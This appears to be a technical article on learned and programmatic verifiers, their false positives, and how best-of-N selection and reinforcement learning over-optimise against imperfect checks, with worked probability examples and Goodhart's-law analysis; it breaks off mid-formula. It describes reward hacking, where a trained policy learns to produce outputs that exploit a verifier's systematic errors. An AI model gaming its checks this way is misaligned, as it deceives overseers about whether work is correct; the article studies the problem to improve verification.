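# Learned verifiers and programmatic ground-truth checks: how proxy checking errs and what happens when search is optimised against it

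## What a verifier is, and how a neural network comes to stand in for a ground-truth check

In machine learning, a verifier judges whether an AI system's output is correct. The system that produces the output is called the generator, and might be a language model that writes solutions to mathematics problems or patches for a faulty program. The verifier either accepts or rejects each output, or gives it a score that should rise with the probability that the output is correct. A programmatic verifier is a program that applies fixed rules, while a learned verifier is a neural network, now usually a language model, trained or prompted to predict correctness.

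Developers use verdicts in two ways. They can have the generator produce many outputs and keep the one with the highest score, which leaves the generator unchanged. Or they can train the generator on the verdicts so that it produces more outputs of the kind the verifier accepts; during this training, the generator is called the policy. In both cases, the verdicts and their errors affect which outputs people eventually receive.

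### Intent, specification and checker

Strictly, ground truth is whether an output does what the person who set the task intended, though people often use the term for a test suite or an answer key. To check an output, somebody first has to write the intention down as a specification, such as an answer key, a set of tests or a formal statement. A checker then has to apply the specification to the output. Errors can enter at either step, and the remedies differ, since a better checker cannot correct a wrong answer key.

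Formal mathematics shows the difference most clearly, because its checkers are so good. A formal proof is one that a computer has checked exhaustively, down to the basic rules of logic, as Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). In Lean, the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, a small component called the kernel does the checking. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a few lines of Lean that seem to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 refutes the statement. The definition still compiles, but no proof of it can pass, so the kernel would reject every submission, including a sound proof of the real theorem.

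Other errors help the solver. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes formal statements that omit part of the original problem and are therefore easier to prove, and others whose hypotheses contradict one another, so that anything can be proved from them. The kernel works correctly in these cases, but it checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement matches the textbook problem.

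The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge released on November 20, 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, shows what it takes to cover every layer. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had already vetted the formal statement, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers, some written by third parties in other programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

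One critic nevertheless called the proof empty, because a geometric condition inside it was defined as "true". Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, answers that the objection confuses what the constructions inside the proof mean with whether the formal derivation is valid. Schiller also distinguishes whether the conclusion follows in the formal theory, whether the checking software is sound, and whether the statement says what people take it to say, and a trivial intermediate step affects none of these. If the statement says what was intended and the checker is sound, the meaning of the intermediate steps is a question for mathematicians who want to understand the proof.

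The checker can fail too. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a short spike in bugs found in the Lean kernel and other proof checkers during 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Breitner responded with a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, and the community used it on the Riemann hypothesis.

So a programmatic check tests exactly whether the specification is met, but it tests whether the intent is met only as well as the specification captures that intent. This is still a large gain because, as *Asking the Right Question* (2026) points out, a person who wants to trust a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needs to read one short statement instead of hundreds of pages of argument. The statement isn't always short. For a recent machine-checked classification of the finite simple groups, the Xena Project counts about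 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

Software has the same structure but a much weaker specification. A test suite lists some inputs and the output expected for each. If the goal is to sort any list but the suite tests only three, a program that returns three stored answers will pass.

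### The programmatic family

Most programmatic verifiers compare an answer with a key, run code, or check a proof. An answer matcher extracts the final answer from a response, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the reference. The comparison may require identical strings, allow a numerical tolerance, or use algebra software to test whether two expressions are equal. A unit-test verifier runs the generated program on prepared inputs and accepts it if the outputs are correct. A proof kernel accepts or rejects a formal proof.

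The form of the answer largely determines which check is available. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses exact matching for one set of factual questions, a mathematical equivalence checker called Math-Verify for arithmetic and competition problems, and test cases for short programs. For trivia, science and medical questions, where a correct answer can be worded in many ways, it uses a language model that sees the question, the reference answer and the response, and replies "YES" or "NO". "Correct" therefore means different things within this study, and for the last group of questions it means that a neural network judged the response correct.

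### Why anyone accepts a proxy

Nobody knows how to write a programmatic check for most of what people ask of a language model. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) observes that work on training with automatic checks has concentrated on mathematics word problems, code and logic puzzles, because their reference answers are structured enough for rules to check. A letter of advice or an explanation of a diagnosis has no reference answer of that kind.

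Even when someone can write a rule for checking answers, the rule is often too literal. In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, Gupta and Joshi note that "1/2" and "0.5" are equal, but a checker that compares strings will reject one if the answer key holds the other. A language model that reads both answers can recognise that they are equal, and this is probably the least ambitious use of a learned verifier.

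Exact checks can also be slow or need a lot of computing power. Schiller needed 52 hours on a 20-core machine to build the Riemann hypothesis archive from source. Anthropic produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the Xena Project's author ran out of memory trying to compile it, succeeding only on a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of RAM. These cases are extreme, but a training run may need to check millions of outputs, and at that scale even a check that takes minutes is a problem.

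Running a learned verifier also takes compute. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) count the compute used by a verifier that writes out its reasoning, with the compute needed to write one solution as the unit. If each verification is λ times as long as a solution, and the verifier writes V verifications per solution, then writing and checking S solutions takes S(1 + λV) units. With λ = 2 and V = 32, which are values from their experiments, writing and checking a solution takes 65 times as much compute as writing it alone.

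### How people build learned verifiers

An outcome verifier scores a finished solution. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) describe the usual way to train one in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. A generator writes many solutions (100 in this paper) to each problem with a known final answer. A program labels each solution correct if its final answer matches the known one and incorrect otherwise, and a second network learns to predict the label from the problem and the solution. The network gives each solution a score r between 0 and 1. The training penalty is −log r for a correct solution and −log(1 − r) for an incorrect one, so confident mistakes are penalised most. The penalty for an incorrect solution is about 0.7 if the network scores it 0.5, and about 6.9 if the network scores it 0.999.

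This network learns to predict the label that the answer matcher assigns. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that a solution reaching the right number through bad reasoning is still labelled "correct", so the outcome verifier learns from the matcher's errors and can add its own. They also found that a large generator with a small verifier did better than the reverse, and suspected that the verifier often relied on coarse heuristics rather than checking the argument thoroughly.

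A process verifier scores each step on the way to the answer. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people mark the steps of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and released 800,000 of these labels across 75,000 solutions. They trained the network on the labels only up to the first wrong step. To rank whole solutions, they multiplied the step scores, which gives the network's estimate of the probability that every step is correct. Ten steps at 0.95 each come to about 0.60, so a long solution can score badly even if no step looks wrong. When choosing solutions to label, they preferred those that their current best verifier rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the verifier had to be mistaken about at least one step in each.

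The same team tested how much the labels matter. They trained small verifiers on identical sets of solutions, changing only the supervision, and used each verifier to pick the best of 500 candidates. The verifiers trained on step labels did best. Among those trained with one label per solution, verifiers whose labels came from the team's large process verifier beat those whose labels came from matching the final answer. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to answer matching accepting solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. The team used the large process verifier in place of human labellers because human labels for every condition would have cost too much.

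Because of that cost, researchers have looked for ways to label steps automatically. One method, Monte Carlo estimation, samples several continuations from a step and scores the step by how often they succeed. This measures whether a particular generator can still reach the goal from that step, which is not quite the same as whether the step is valid. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), people inspected 450 step labels and corrected 46 of them, about 10%.

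Labels can also come from formal tools. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) uses the logic solver Z3 to test individual steps of logical arguments, while *LeanPRM* (2026) uses labels from Lean to train a verifier that then reads only ordinary mathematical prose. Although such labels may be close to exact, the trained network's verdicts on new text are still predictions. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes this distinction when it describes its own rule-based step checks as "checked rather than predicted".

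A judge is a language model that gives its verdict in words. The simplest kind needs no special training. A developer prompts a model to say whether an answer is correct, and may include a reference solution. If there is a reference, the judge mostly has to check whether the two answers agree. Otherwise it has to find any error by itself, on problems it may not be able to solve.

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, also train the judge. Their model writes a step-by-step critique of a solution, then answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the solution is correct. The score is the probability it assigns to "Yes", averaged over 32 critiques. To make training data, they give a language model a reference solution, have it critique other solutions, and keep only the critiques that reach the right verdict. Once trained, the verifier does not need a reference solution.

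One problem illustrates the benefit of having a verifier write a critique. A man replaces a $60 cable package with streaming. One service costs $10, and two others cost $10 each with 20% off for the bundle. The solution under review overlooks "each", prices the bundle at $8 instead of $16, and concludes that he saves $42, when the correct answer is $34. A conventional outcome verifier scored this solution 0.999. The critique-writing verifier found the error and scored it 0.0015. The method's developers chose this single example, but it shows how a fluent wrong solution can get a near-perfect score from a network that doesn't have to write out its check.

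For open-ended tasks, the judge often works from a rubric, a list of criteria that a good response should meet. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes the two parts of such a verifier as a rubric generator, which proposes criteria for the task, and a judge, which evaluates responses against them. The specification is then learned as well as the checker, so even a perfect judge will quite reliably reward the wrong thing if the rubric is poor.

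A judge's repeatability is easy to confuse with its accuracy. *Rubricon* (2026) compares judges with expert graders on more than 3,400 response-criterion pairs, and separately reports that its preferred judge, GPT-5 mini, agreed with itself on 97.2% of criteria over eight runs. Self-agreement would be just as high for a judge that made the same mistakes every time.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 solutions, of which 200 are correct, and a verifier accepts 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones.

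| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong solutions | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

The 80 wrong solutions that the verifier accepts are false positives, and the 20 correct ones that it rejects are false negatives. The true positive rate is 180 out of 200, or 90%, and the false positive rate is 80 out of 800, or 10%. Precision, the share of accepted solutions that are correct, is 180 out of 260, or about 69%. Nearly a third of the accepted solutions are therefore wrong, even though the verifier classifies 90% of correct solutions and 90% of wrong ones correctly.

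Precision depends on the generator as much as on the verifier, so precision measured on easy problems is a poor guide to precision on hard ones. If both rates stay the same but the problems are harder, so that only 20 of the 1,000 solutions are correct, the verifier accepts 18 correct solutions and 98 wrong ones, and precision drops to about 16%.

Youden's index, J, is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, here 0.8. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. If a verifier returns scores, both rates depend on the threshold its user chooses for acceptance. If a stricter threshold accepts 60% of the correct solutions and 2% of the wrong ones, precision in the original example rises to 88% while J falls to 0.58. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes.

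To calculate any of these numbers, someone must first sort the solutions into correct and wrong by a better method than the verifier under test, and must choose what counts as correct. Gupta and Joshi point out that accepting a correct answer with flawed steps is a true positive if the designer wanted right answers, but a false positive if the designer wanted valid reasoning.

They also separate errors by structure, following earlier experimental work. A random error is a wrong verdict that occurs by chance, with a probability that depends only on whether the output is correct. A systematic error occurs whenever the output has some property, such as a certain format or opening phrase. An exploitable error is a systematic false positive whose trigger the policy can learn to produce. The confusion table does not distinguish these types. The 80 false positives could be random, or they could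 all be solutions that open with the same confident sentence.

### Selection, training and over-optimisation

The simplest way to use a verifier for selection is best-of-N, in which the generator produces N outputs and the user gets the one the verifier scores highest. There is no threshold, so only the top of the ranking matters. The common alternative without a verifier is majority voting, or self-consistency, which returns the most frequent final answer. Best-of-N can in principle find a correct answer that appears only once in a hundred attempts, which majority voting never will, but it can also return a wrong answer that appears just once if the verifier mistakenly scores it highest.

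Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a policy on the verdicts of an automatic check. In the common version that Gupta and Joshi describe, the policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, and the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0. The training algorithm calculates each response's weight by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. It then makes responses with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. If the verifier accepts two responses out of eight, the average is 0.25, each accepted response gets a weight of about +1.7, and each rejected one gets about −0.6. A false positive gets the same +1.7 as a correct answer. If all eight receive the same verdict, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

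Both methods shift the distribution of outputs away from the original generator's. KL divergence measures the size of this shift. For each output drawn from the new distribution, we divide its probability under the new distribution by its probability under the original, then take the logarithm. KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence during training to keep the policy near its starting point.

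Search pressure here means how hard a procedure selects or trains for a high score, through more samples, deeper search or more training steps. The proxy score is the score that the verifier in use assigns to an output, and the true score is the one that a trusted check assigns to the same output. At low pressure the two usually rise together, which is why verifiers are useful. Over-optimisation occurs when more pressure keeps raising the proxy score while the true score stalls or falls. When a trained policy gets its reward through the verifier's errors instead of by doing the task, this is usually called reward hacking.

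Detecting this requires a true score from a separate source. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that the test is circular if a language-model judge supplies the training reward and a judge from the same family grades the result. It recommends using an unrelated judge, a held-out set of human ratings or a programmatic check.

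## What the mathematics predicts when more candidates are drawn against an imperfect check

Each extra attempt a generator makes at a problem raises the probability that at least one attempt is correct. But the user receives only one attempt, which the verifier selects, so the benefit of extra attempts depends on the verifier's errors. For simple verifiers, a short probability calculation gives this benefit exactly.

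### Accept-or-reject checks

Suppose each solution to a problem is correct with probability p, independently of the others, and the verifier has true positive rate t and false positive rate f. The system draws N solutions and returns one of the accepted ones at random. If the verifier rejects all N, the system returns nothing, which counts as a failure.

The verifier accepts a draw that is also correct with probability a = tp. It accepts a draw of either kind with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). So it accepts at least one of the N draws with probability 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ, and an accepted solution is correct with probability a/s. Multiplying the two gives

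success = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves this formula and extends it to budgets split between several generators.

For the verifier in the confusion table above, p = 0.2, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, so a = 0.18 and s = 0.26. Ten draws give a success rate of 0.692 × (1 − 0.74¹⁰), or 66%, while a perfect check would give 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. More draws raise only the second factor in the verifier's formula, so success can never exceed a/s, the verifier's precision of 69%. The success rate is practically at this ceiling after 20 draws.

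On harder problems the ceiling is much lower. With p = 0.01 and the same verifier, it is about 8%, whereas a perfect check would already reach 63% after 100 draws. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) concludes that if a strong model's accuracy on a single attempt is higher than a weak model's precision after checking, the weak model cannot catch up by resampling, however much compute it gets.

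Dividing through by a turns the ceiling into 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)(f/t)), so for a given generator it depends only on the ratio f/t. If there are no false positives (f = 0), the ceiling is 100% for any t above zero, and false negatives only increase the number of draws needed. A verifier that rejects half of the correct solutions, for example, needs about twice as many. The stricter threshold in the earlier example (t = 0.6 and f = 0.02, with a ceiling of 88%) can therefore improve results even though it rejects more correct solutions. It does worse than the looser one at five draws (46% against 54%) but slightly better at ten (68% against 66%), so the best threshold depends on how many draws the user can make.

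The formula never falls as N grows, partly because it treats a wrong answer as no worse than no answer. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, no answer 0 and a wrong answer −1, and that half of the problems are easy (p = 0.5) and half are hard (p = 0.01). With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, 90% of the accepted answers to easy problems are correct, compared with 8% for hard problems. The verifier soon accepts an answer to nearly every easy problem, so most later acceptances are wrong answers to hard problems. The average value peaks at 0.23 with three draws and is negative beyond 28. Stroebl and colleagues describe the same mechanism in programming tasks.

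### Asking the same judge again

One way to reduce a judge's errors is to call it several times and take the majority verdict. This works very well when the errors are random and independent. For the verifier above, the majority of three calls has a true positive rate of 97.2% and a false positive rate of 2.8%, which raises the ceiling from 69% to 90%.

But a judge that misreads a solution once will often misread it again. Iyengar models this by giving each solution its own probability q of being accepted on any one call. If q is always 0 or 1, every call gives the same verdict and a majority vote changes nothing. If q is between 0 and 1, a majority vote makes the judge's more likely verdict on that solution even more likely, whether it is right or wrong.

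Suppose the judge accepts each correct solution with probability q = 0.9. Among the wrong solutions, one in eight is deceptive and has q = 0.8, and the judge never accepts the rest. On a single call, t is 0.9 and f is 0.1, as before. With very many calls, the majority vote accepts all the correct solutions and all the deceptive ones, so t rises to 1 and f to 0.125. At p = 0.2, the ceiling falls from 69% to 67%, even though the majority vote uses much more compute.

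Iyengar proves that repeated calls lower the ceiling exactly when majority voting multiplies the false positive rate by a larger factor than the true positive rate. Real language-model judges met this condition on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Using different judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem, since a third of the wrong MATH-500 answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges.

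### Scored checks and the ROC curve

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that, for verifiers that return scores, best-of-N accuracy on any one problem depends only on p and the verifier's ROC curve.

The reasoning goes as follows. Write T(F) for the true positive rate at false positive rate F. Pick a wrong output at random, and let F be the share of wrong outputs that score higher than it does. The share of correct outputs that score higher is then T(F). Another draw scores lower than this output with probability

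ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F)),

and the output wins only if all N − 1 other draws score lower, which has probability ψ(F)ᴺ⁻¹. F is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and any of the N draws could be the wrong winner. So

accuracy = 1 − N(1 − p) ∫₀¹ ψ(F)ᴺ⁻¹ dF.

For a perfect verifier, T(F) is always 1, and the integral reduces to 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. The formula depends on the scores only through T(F). For example, a verifier that overrates every output by the same amount still ranks outputs as the true score does. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this case to show that miscalibration alone does no harm in best-of-N.

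When the higher-scoring of two draws is selected, accuracy is p² + 2p(1 − p)A, where p is the accuracy of a single draw and A is the area under the verifier's ROC curve. A is the probability that a random correct output outscores a random wrong one, which is close to what developers usually report as a verifier's accuracy. With p = 0.2 and A = 0.9, a second draw raises accuracy from 20% to 33%.

With very many draws only the top scores matter, and these correspond to the start of the ROC curve at the bottom left. Let T′(0) be the slope there, which tells how many times likelier a correct output is than a wrong one to get a top score. Dorner and colleagues show that accuracy tends to

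T′(0)p / (T′(0)p + 1 − p).

With p = 0.2, a slope of 9 gives an accuracy of 69%, the same as the accept-or-reject check with t/f = 9. A slope of 1 gives 20%, no better than picking at random, and a slope of 0 gives zero. If the curve starts with a vertical stretch, meaning that some correct outputs outscore every wrong one, accuracy tends to 100%.

The area under a verifier's ROC curve and the curve's slope at the origin can vary almost independently, so accuracy at small N is a poor guide to accuracy at large N. Dorner and colleagues show that for any verifier whose best-of-N accuracy levels off below 100%, and any number of draws n, there are two other verifiers that match its accuracy as closely as desired up to n draws. With further draws, the accuracy of one goes to 100% and that of the other goes to zero.

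*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) bounds how much an experiment with few candidates can miss. If two verifiers differ only in the top fraction δ of their scores, their best-of-N accuracies differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ, which is less than Nδ. An error confined to the top 0.1% of scores can therefore shift best-of-10 accuracy by at most one percentage point, but best-of-1,000 accuracy by as much as 63 points.

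Dorner and colleagues prove that drawing more candidates never reduces accuracy if the ROC curve is concave, which means that an output's chance of being correct never decreases as its score rises.

### Normally distributed errors slow the climb

Quality often comes in degrees, and then the simplest model uses the normal distribution. Let G be an output's true score and P its proxy score, both scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with correlation ρ. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, split the true score into a part that the proxy predicts and a remainder:

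G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) Z,

where Z is normal with mean 0 and independent of P. Best-of-N chooses by P alone, so it learns nothing about Z, and the winner's Z still averages 0. The winner's expected true score is therefore ρ times the expected maximum of N proxy scores.

For normal scores, the highest proxy score averages about 1.5 with 10 draws, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000. If ρ = 0.5, the winner's true score averages half as much, or about 0.8, 1.25 and 1.6, so the user gets half the improvement that the proxy scores suggest. As long as ρ is positive, this model predicts that the winner's average true score keeps rising with N, though more slowly than its proxy score, because the expected maximum keeps rising.

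An imperfect verifier can need many more draws to match a perfect one. For large N the expected maximum grows like √(2 ln N), so matching what a perfect verifier achieves with N draws takes about N^(1/ρ²) draws, which is N⁴ at ρ = 0.5. Reddy M and Karmakar warn that this formula overstates the number of draws needed at practical values of N. At ρ = 0.5, matching a perfect verifier's best of 10 takes fewer than 600 draws by the exact calculation, while the formula gives 10,000. They also found that the correlation was a poor predictor outside the normal model, with errors in both directions. In one synthetic programming task, a verifier with ρ of about 0.5 achieved only 0.32 of a perfect verifier's value at N = 4,096.

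Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had earlier derived an equivalent result for a proxy equal to the true score plus independent normal noise. Each extra point of proxy score then raises the true score by Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)) points, where X is the true score and Z the noise. They noted that something other than this kind of noise must therefore have caused the true scores to fall in their own experiments.

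### A rare error at the top of the ranking

Accuracy can fall as more candidates are drawn even if very few outputs fool the verifier. Suppose that 20% of a generator's outputs are correct, 79.9% are plainly wrong and get low scores, and 0.1% are wrong in a way that makes the verifier score them above everything else. Best-of-N returns a correct output if no draw comes from the 0.1% and at least one draw is correct. The probability that no draw comes from the 0.1% is 0.999ᴺ. Subtracting the probability that every draw is plainly wrong, 0.799ᴺ, gives an accuracy of 0.999ᴺ − 0.799ᴺ.

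| Draws (N) | Best-of-N | Random pick from the accepted outputs | Perfect check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 88% | 89% | 89% |
| 24 | 97% | 99% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 90% | 99.5% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 99.5% | 100% |

The verifier is almost perfect by the usual measure, since it ranks a random correct output above a random wrong one 99.9% of the time. It also looks almost perfect in best-of-N selection up to about 24 draws, but accuracy peaks there and then falls towards zero. This happens because the ROC curve starts with a short horizontal stretch, which means that a few wrong outputs score above every correct one. Making those outputs a thousand times rarer would only delay the fall, with accuracy at 99.9% after 1,000 draws and 37% after a million.

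The third column applies a threshold to the same verifier's scores. The threshold accepts the correct outputs and the 0.1% but rejects the plainly wrong ones, and the system returns an accepted output at random. Accuracy levels off at 0.2/0.201, or 99.5%, and never falls. The verifier makes the same errors in both columns, but choosing the highest-scoring output concentrates on those errors as N grows, while choosing at random from the accepted outputs does not.

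The accuracy curve can turn more than once. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four possible shapes: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and immediate decline. Their theorem says the curve has at most one turning point whatever the true score looks like, which is too strong. If the example also includes one output in a million that is correct and scores above even the bad 0.1%, accuracy rises to 97%, falls below 1% near 7,000 draws, and is back above 60% at a million. Gui and colleagues make the safer claim that the accuracy curve can have no more turns than the curve of true quality against score rank.

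### Goodhart's law and the tails of the error

People know this general problem as Goodhart's law, usually in the form "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Embedded Agency* (2019) follows a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant with four mechanisms, two of which correspond to the models above. Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever the proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly, as when a coach picks basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates are better than average, but not by as much as their height suggests. The normal model above is a case of this. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation reaches a region where the correlation no longer holds, as with the 0.1% of outputs in the example. (The other two are causal and adversarial Goodhart. In the adversarial kind another agent works to exploit the measure, whereas plain best-of-N uses a fixed generator.)

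Which of the two occurs depends largely on how often the verifier makes very large errors. Suppose a correct output has a true score of 1, a wrong output has a true score of 0, and the verifier adds an independent error to each. An output with proxy score x is then either correct with an error of x − 1 or wrong with an error of x. The more likely an error of x − 1 is relative to an error of x, the more strongly a high score x indicates that the output is correct.

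- With normal errors, the smaller error becomes overwhelmingly likelier as x grows. Top scores are then almost certainly correct, and accuracy tends to 100%.
- With Laplace errors, whose probability shrinks by a constant factor for each extra point, the advantage stays the same however high the score. If that factor is e² and p = 0.2, accuracy levels off at 65%.
- With power-law errors, the advantage vanishes. An error of 99 is hardly likelier than an error of 100, so an extreme score is no evidence of correctness, and accuracy rises at first and then returns to p.

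Gui and colleagues prove these three outcomes for any bounded true score. They also find that the return can be very slow. In their simulations with Student-t errors, which have power-law tails, accuracy clearly fell when the tails were heaviest, but it was still rising at 512 draws when the tails were much thinner (30 degrees of freedom).

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation of the proxy is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between proxy and goal.

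Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, extend the argument to training with a penalty on KL divergence. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential. They prove that if the proxy score is heavy-tailed, some policy reaches an arbitrarily high average proxy score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model. When the true score is light-tailed, that policy barely improves on the original model's true score.

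A numerical example shows why the KL penalty fails to discourage rare, enormous errors. Suppose an output scores above x with probability 1/x³. One output in a billion then scores above 1,000, and such outputs average 1,500. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises the average score by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15. A policy that produces outputs scoring above a million once in 100,000 attempts also raises the average by about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003.

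Best-of-N cannot imitate such a policy with few draws, because it can multiply the probability of any output by at most N. To return one-in-a-billion outputs 1% of the time, it needs about ten million draws. Its KL divergence is then about 15, by the formula that Gao and colleagues use, ln N − (N − 1)/N. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* similarly concludes that best-of-N does not show the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart when the tails are no heavier than a stretched exponential. Best-of-N can still drift back to the generator's average, as with the power-law errors above.

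Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, which are learned scorers of the kind used in training. On text written by a language model, one model's scores looked roughly normal. Their theorems rule out a fall in true quality if errors are light-tailed and independent of that quality, but Gao and colleagues had observed a fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality.

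### Noise that depends on quality

Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample to the idea that light tails are enough. True quality is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The verifier scores outputs exactly if they are more than one standard deviation from the mean, and adds normal noise with standard deviation 2 to the rest. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, but very high scores still come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large positive errors. Outputs that score above 1 have an average quality of about 0.74, while those that score above 4 average only about 0.32. At more extreme scores the average slowly rises again. Kwa and colleagues put its limit at 0, but the limit is 1, because the highest-scoring outputs come increasingly from the upper edge of the noisy band. If the errors were independent of quality, the average would grow without bound.

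Gui and colleagues prove that when noise is normal and its spread varies with quality, best-of-N converges on the quality level where the noise is greatest as N grows. If that level is below average, best-of-N ends up worse than a random pick. This happened in some of their simulations, and in one such case the verifier still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

For right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Let both sets of scores be normal, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. The means decide the contest at small N, but the highest of N scores grows roughly as μ + σ√(2 ln N), so the standard deviations decide it at large N. If correct answers have the higher mean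 and wrong ones the larger spread, accuracy first rises and then falls to zero. Equating the two maxima gives the approximate number of draws at which the wrong answers catch up:

N* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

With σ_c = 1 and σ_w = 1.5, N* is about 3,000 when the gap between the means is 2, but about 7 when the gap is 1. A modest loss of discrimination can therefore bring the danger down from budgets few people use to budgets nearly everyone uses.

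Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, also drop the assumption of independence and conclude that with light tails on both sides, dependence does not change the nature of the effect. This is hard to reconcile with the counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, in which dependence alone stops true quality from growing. The two papers probably cover different kinds of dependence or define a change in the effect differently.

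### Bounds that need no model of the error

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask what can be guaranteed if one knows only the verifier's mean squared error, ε², averaged over the generator's own outputs. They compare best-of-N with a better policy, and measure how far that policy is from the generator with a coverage coefficient, C. This is the ratio of an output's probability under the better policy to its probability under the generator, averaged over the better policy's outputs. If the better policy returns only correct answers, in the same relative proportions as the generator, C is 1/p, where p is the probability that the generator's answer is correct.

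Up to constant factors, and with true scores between 0 and 1, best-of-N falls short of the better policy by at most

C ln(1/ε)/N + √(Nε²).

The first term shrinks with N because more draws are more likely to include a good output. The second grows with N because best-of-N multiplies the probability of any output by at most N. An output that the verifier badly misjudges can therefore become up to N times as common as it was when the average error was measured.

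If the verifier in the three-class example scores the bad 0.1% at practically 1 and makes no other substantial errors, ε² is about 0.001. The second term then reaches 1 at N = 1,000, about where best-of-N has collapsed. At 24 draws the term is 0.15 but the actual loss is below 0.03. The bound is pessimistic there because it must cover the worst arrangement of errors with the same ε². Huang and colleagues show that for some arrangements the loss does grow like √(Nε²).

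Even with the best choice of N, the guaranteed bound on the loss shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), and best-of-N provably can do no better in general. The limit for any method that uses the same scores is proportional to √(Cε²), which is smaller when ε is small. Some of the loss therefore comes from picking the maximum rather than from the verifier.

*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) uses the same coverage coefficient for accept-or-reject checks. It treats sampling as moving probability from the generator's distribution to an ideal policy's, and defines the transport cost as the smallest share of outputs that must change. The user sets a limit β on the coverage coefficient, which restricts how far the result may depart from the generator.

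In the transport regime, which starts at β = 1, raising β improves the ideal policy but also increases the transport cost, so the real sampler can fall further behind the ideal. At β = 1/p the ideal policy is always correct and the transport cost stops growing. A policy-improvement regime can follow, in which a good enough verifier lets the sampler narrow the gap. In the last regime, saturation, raising β further makes no difference.

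For a system that resamples until the verifier accepts, with β above 1/p, the remaining shortfall is

(1 − p)(1 − (p/s)J),

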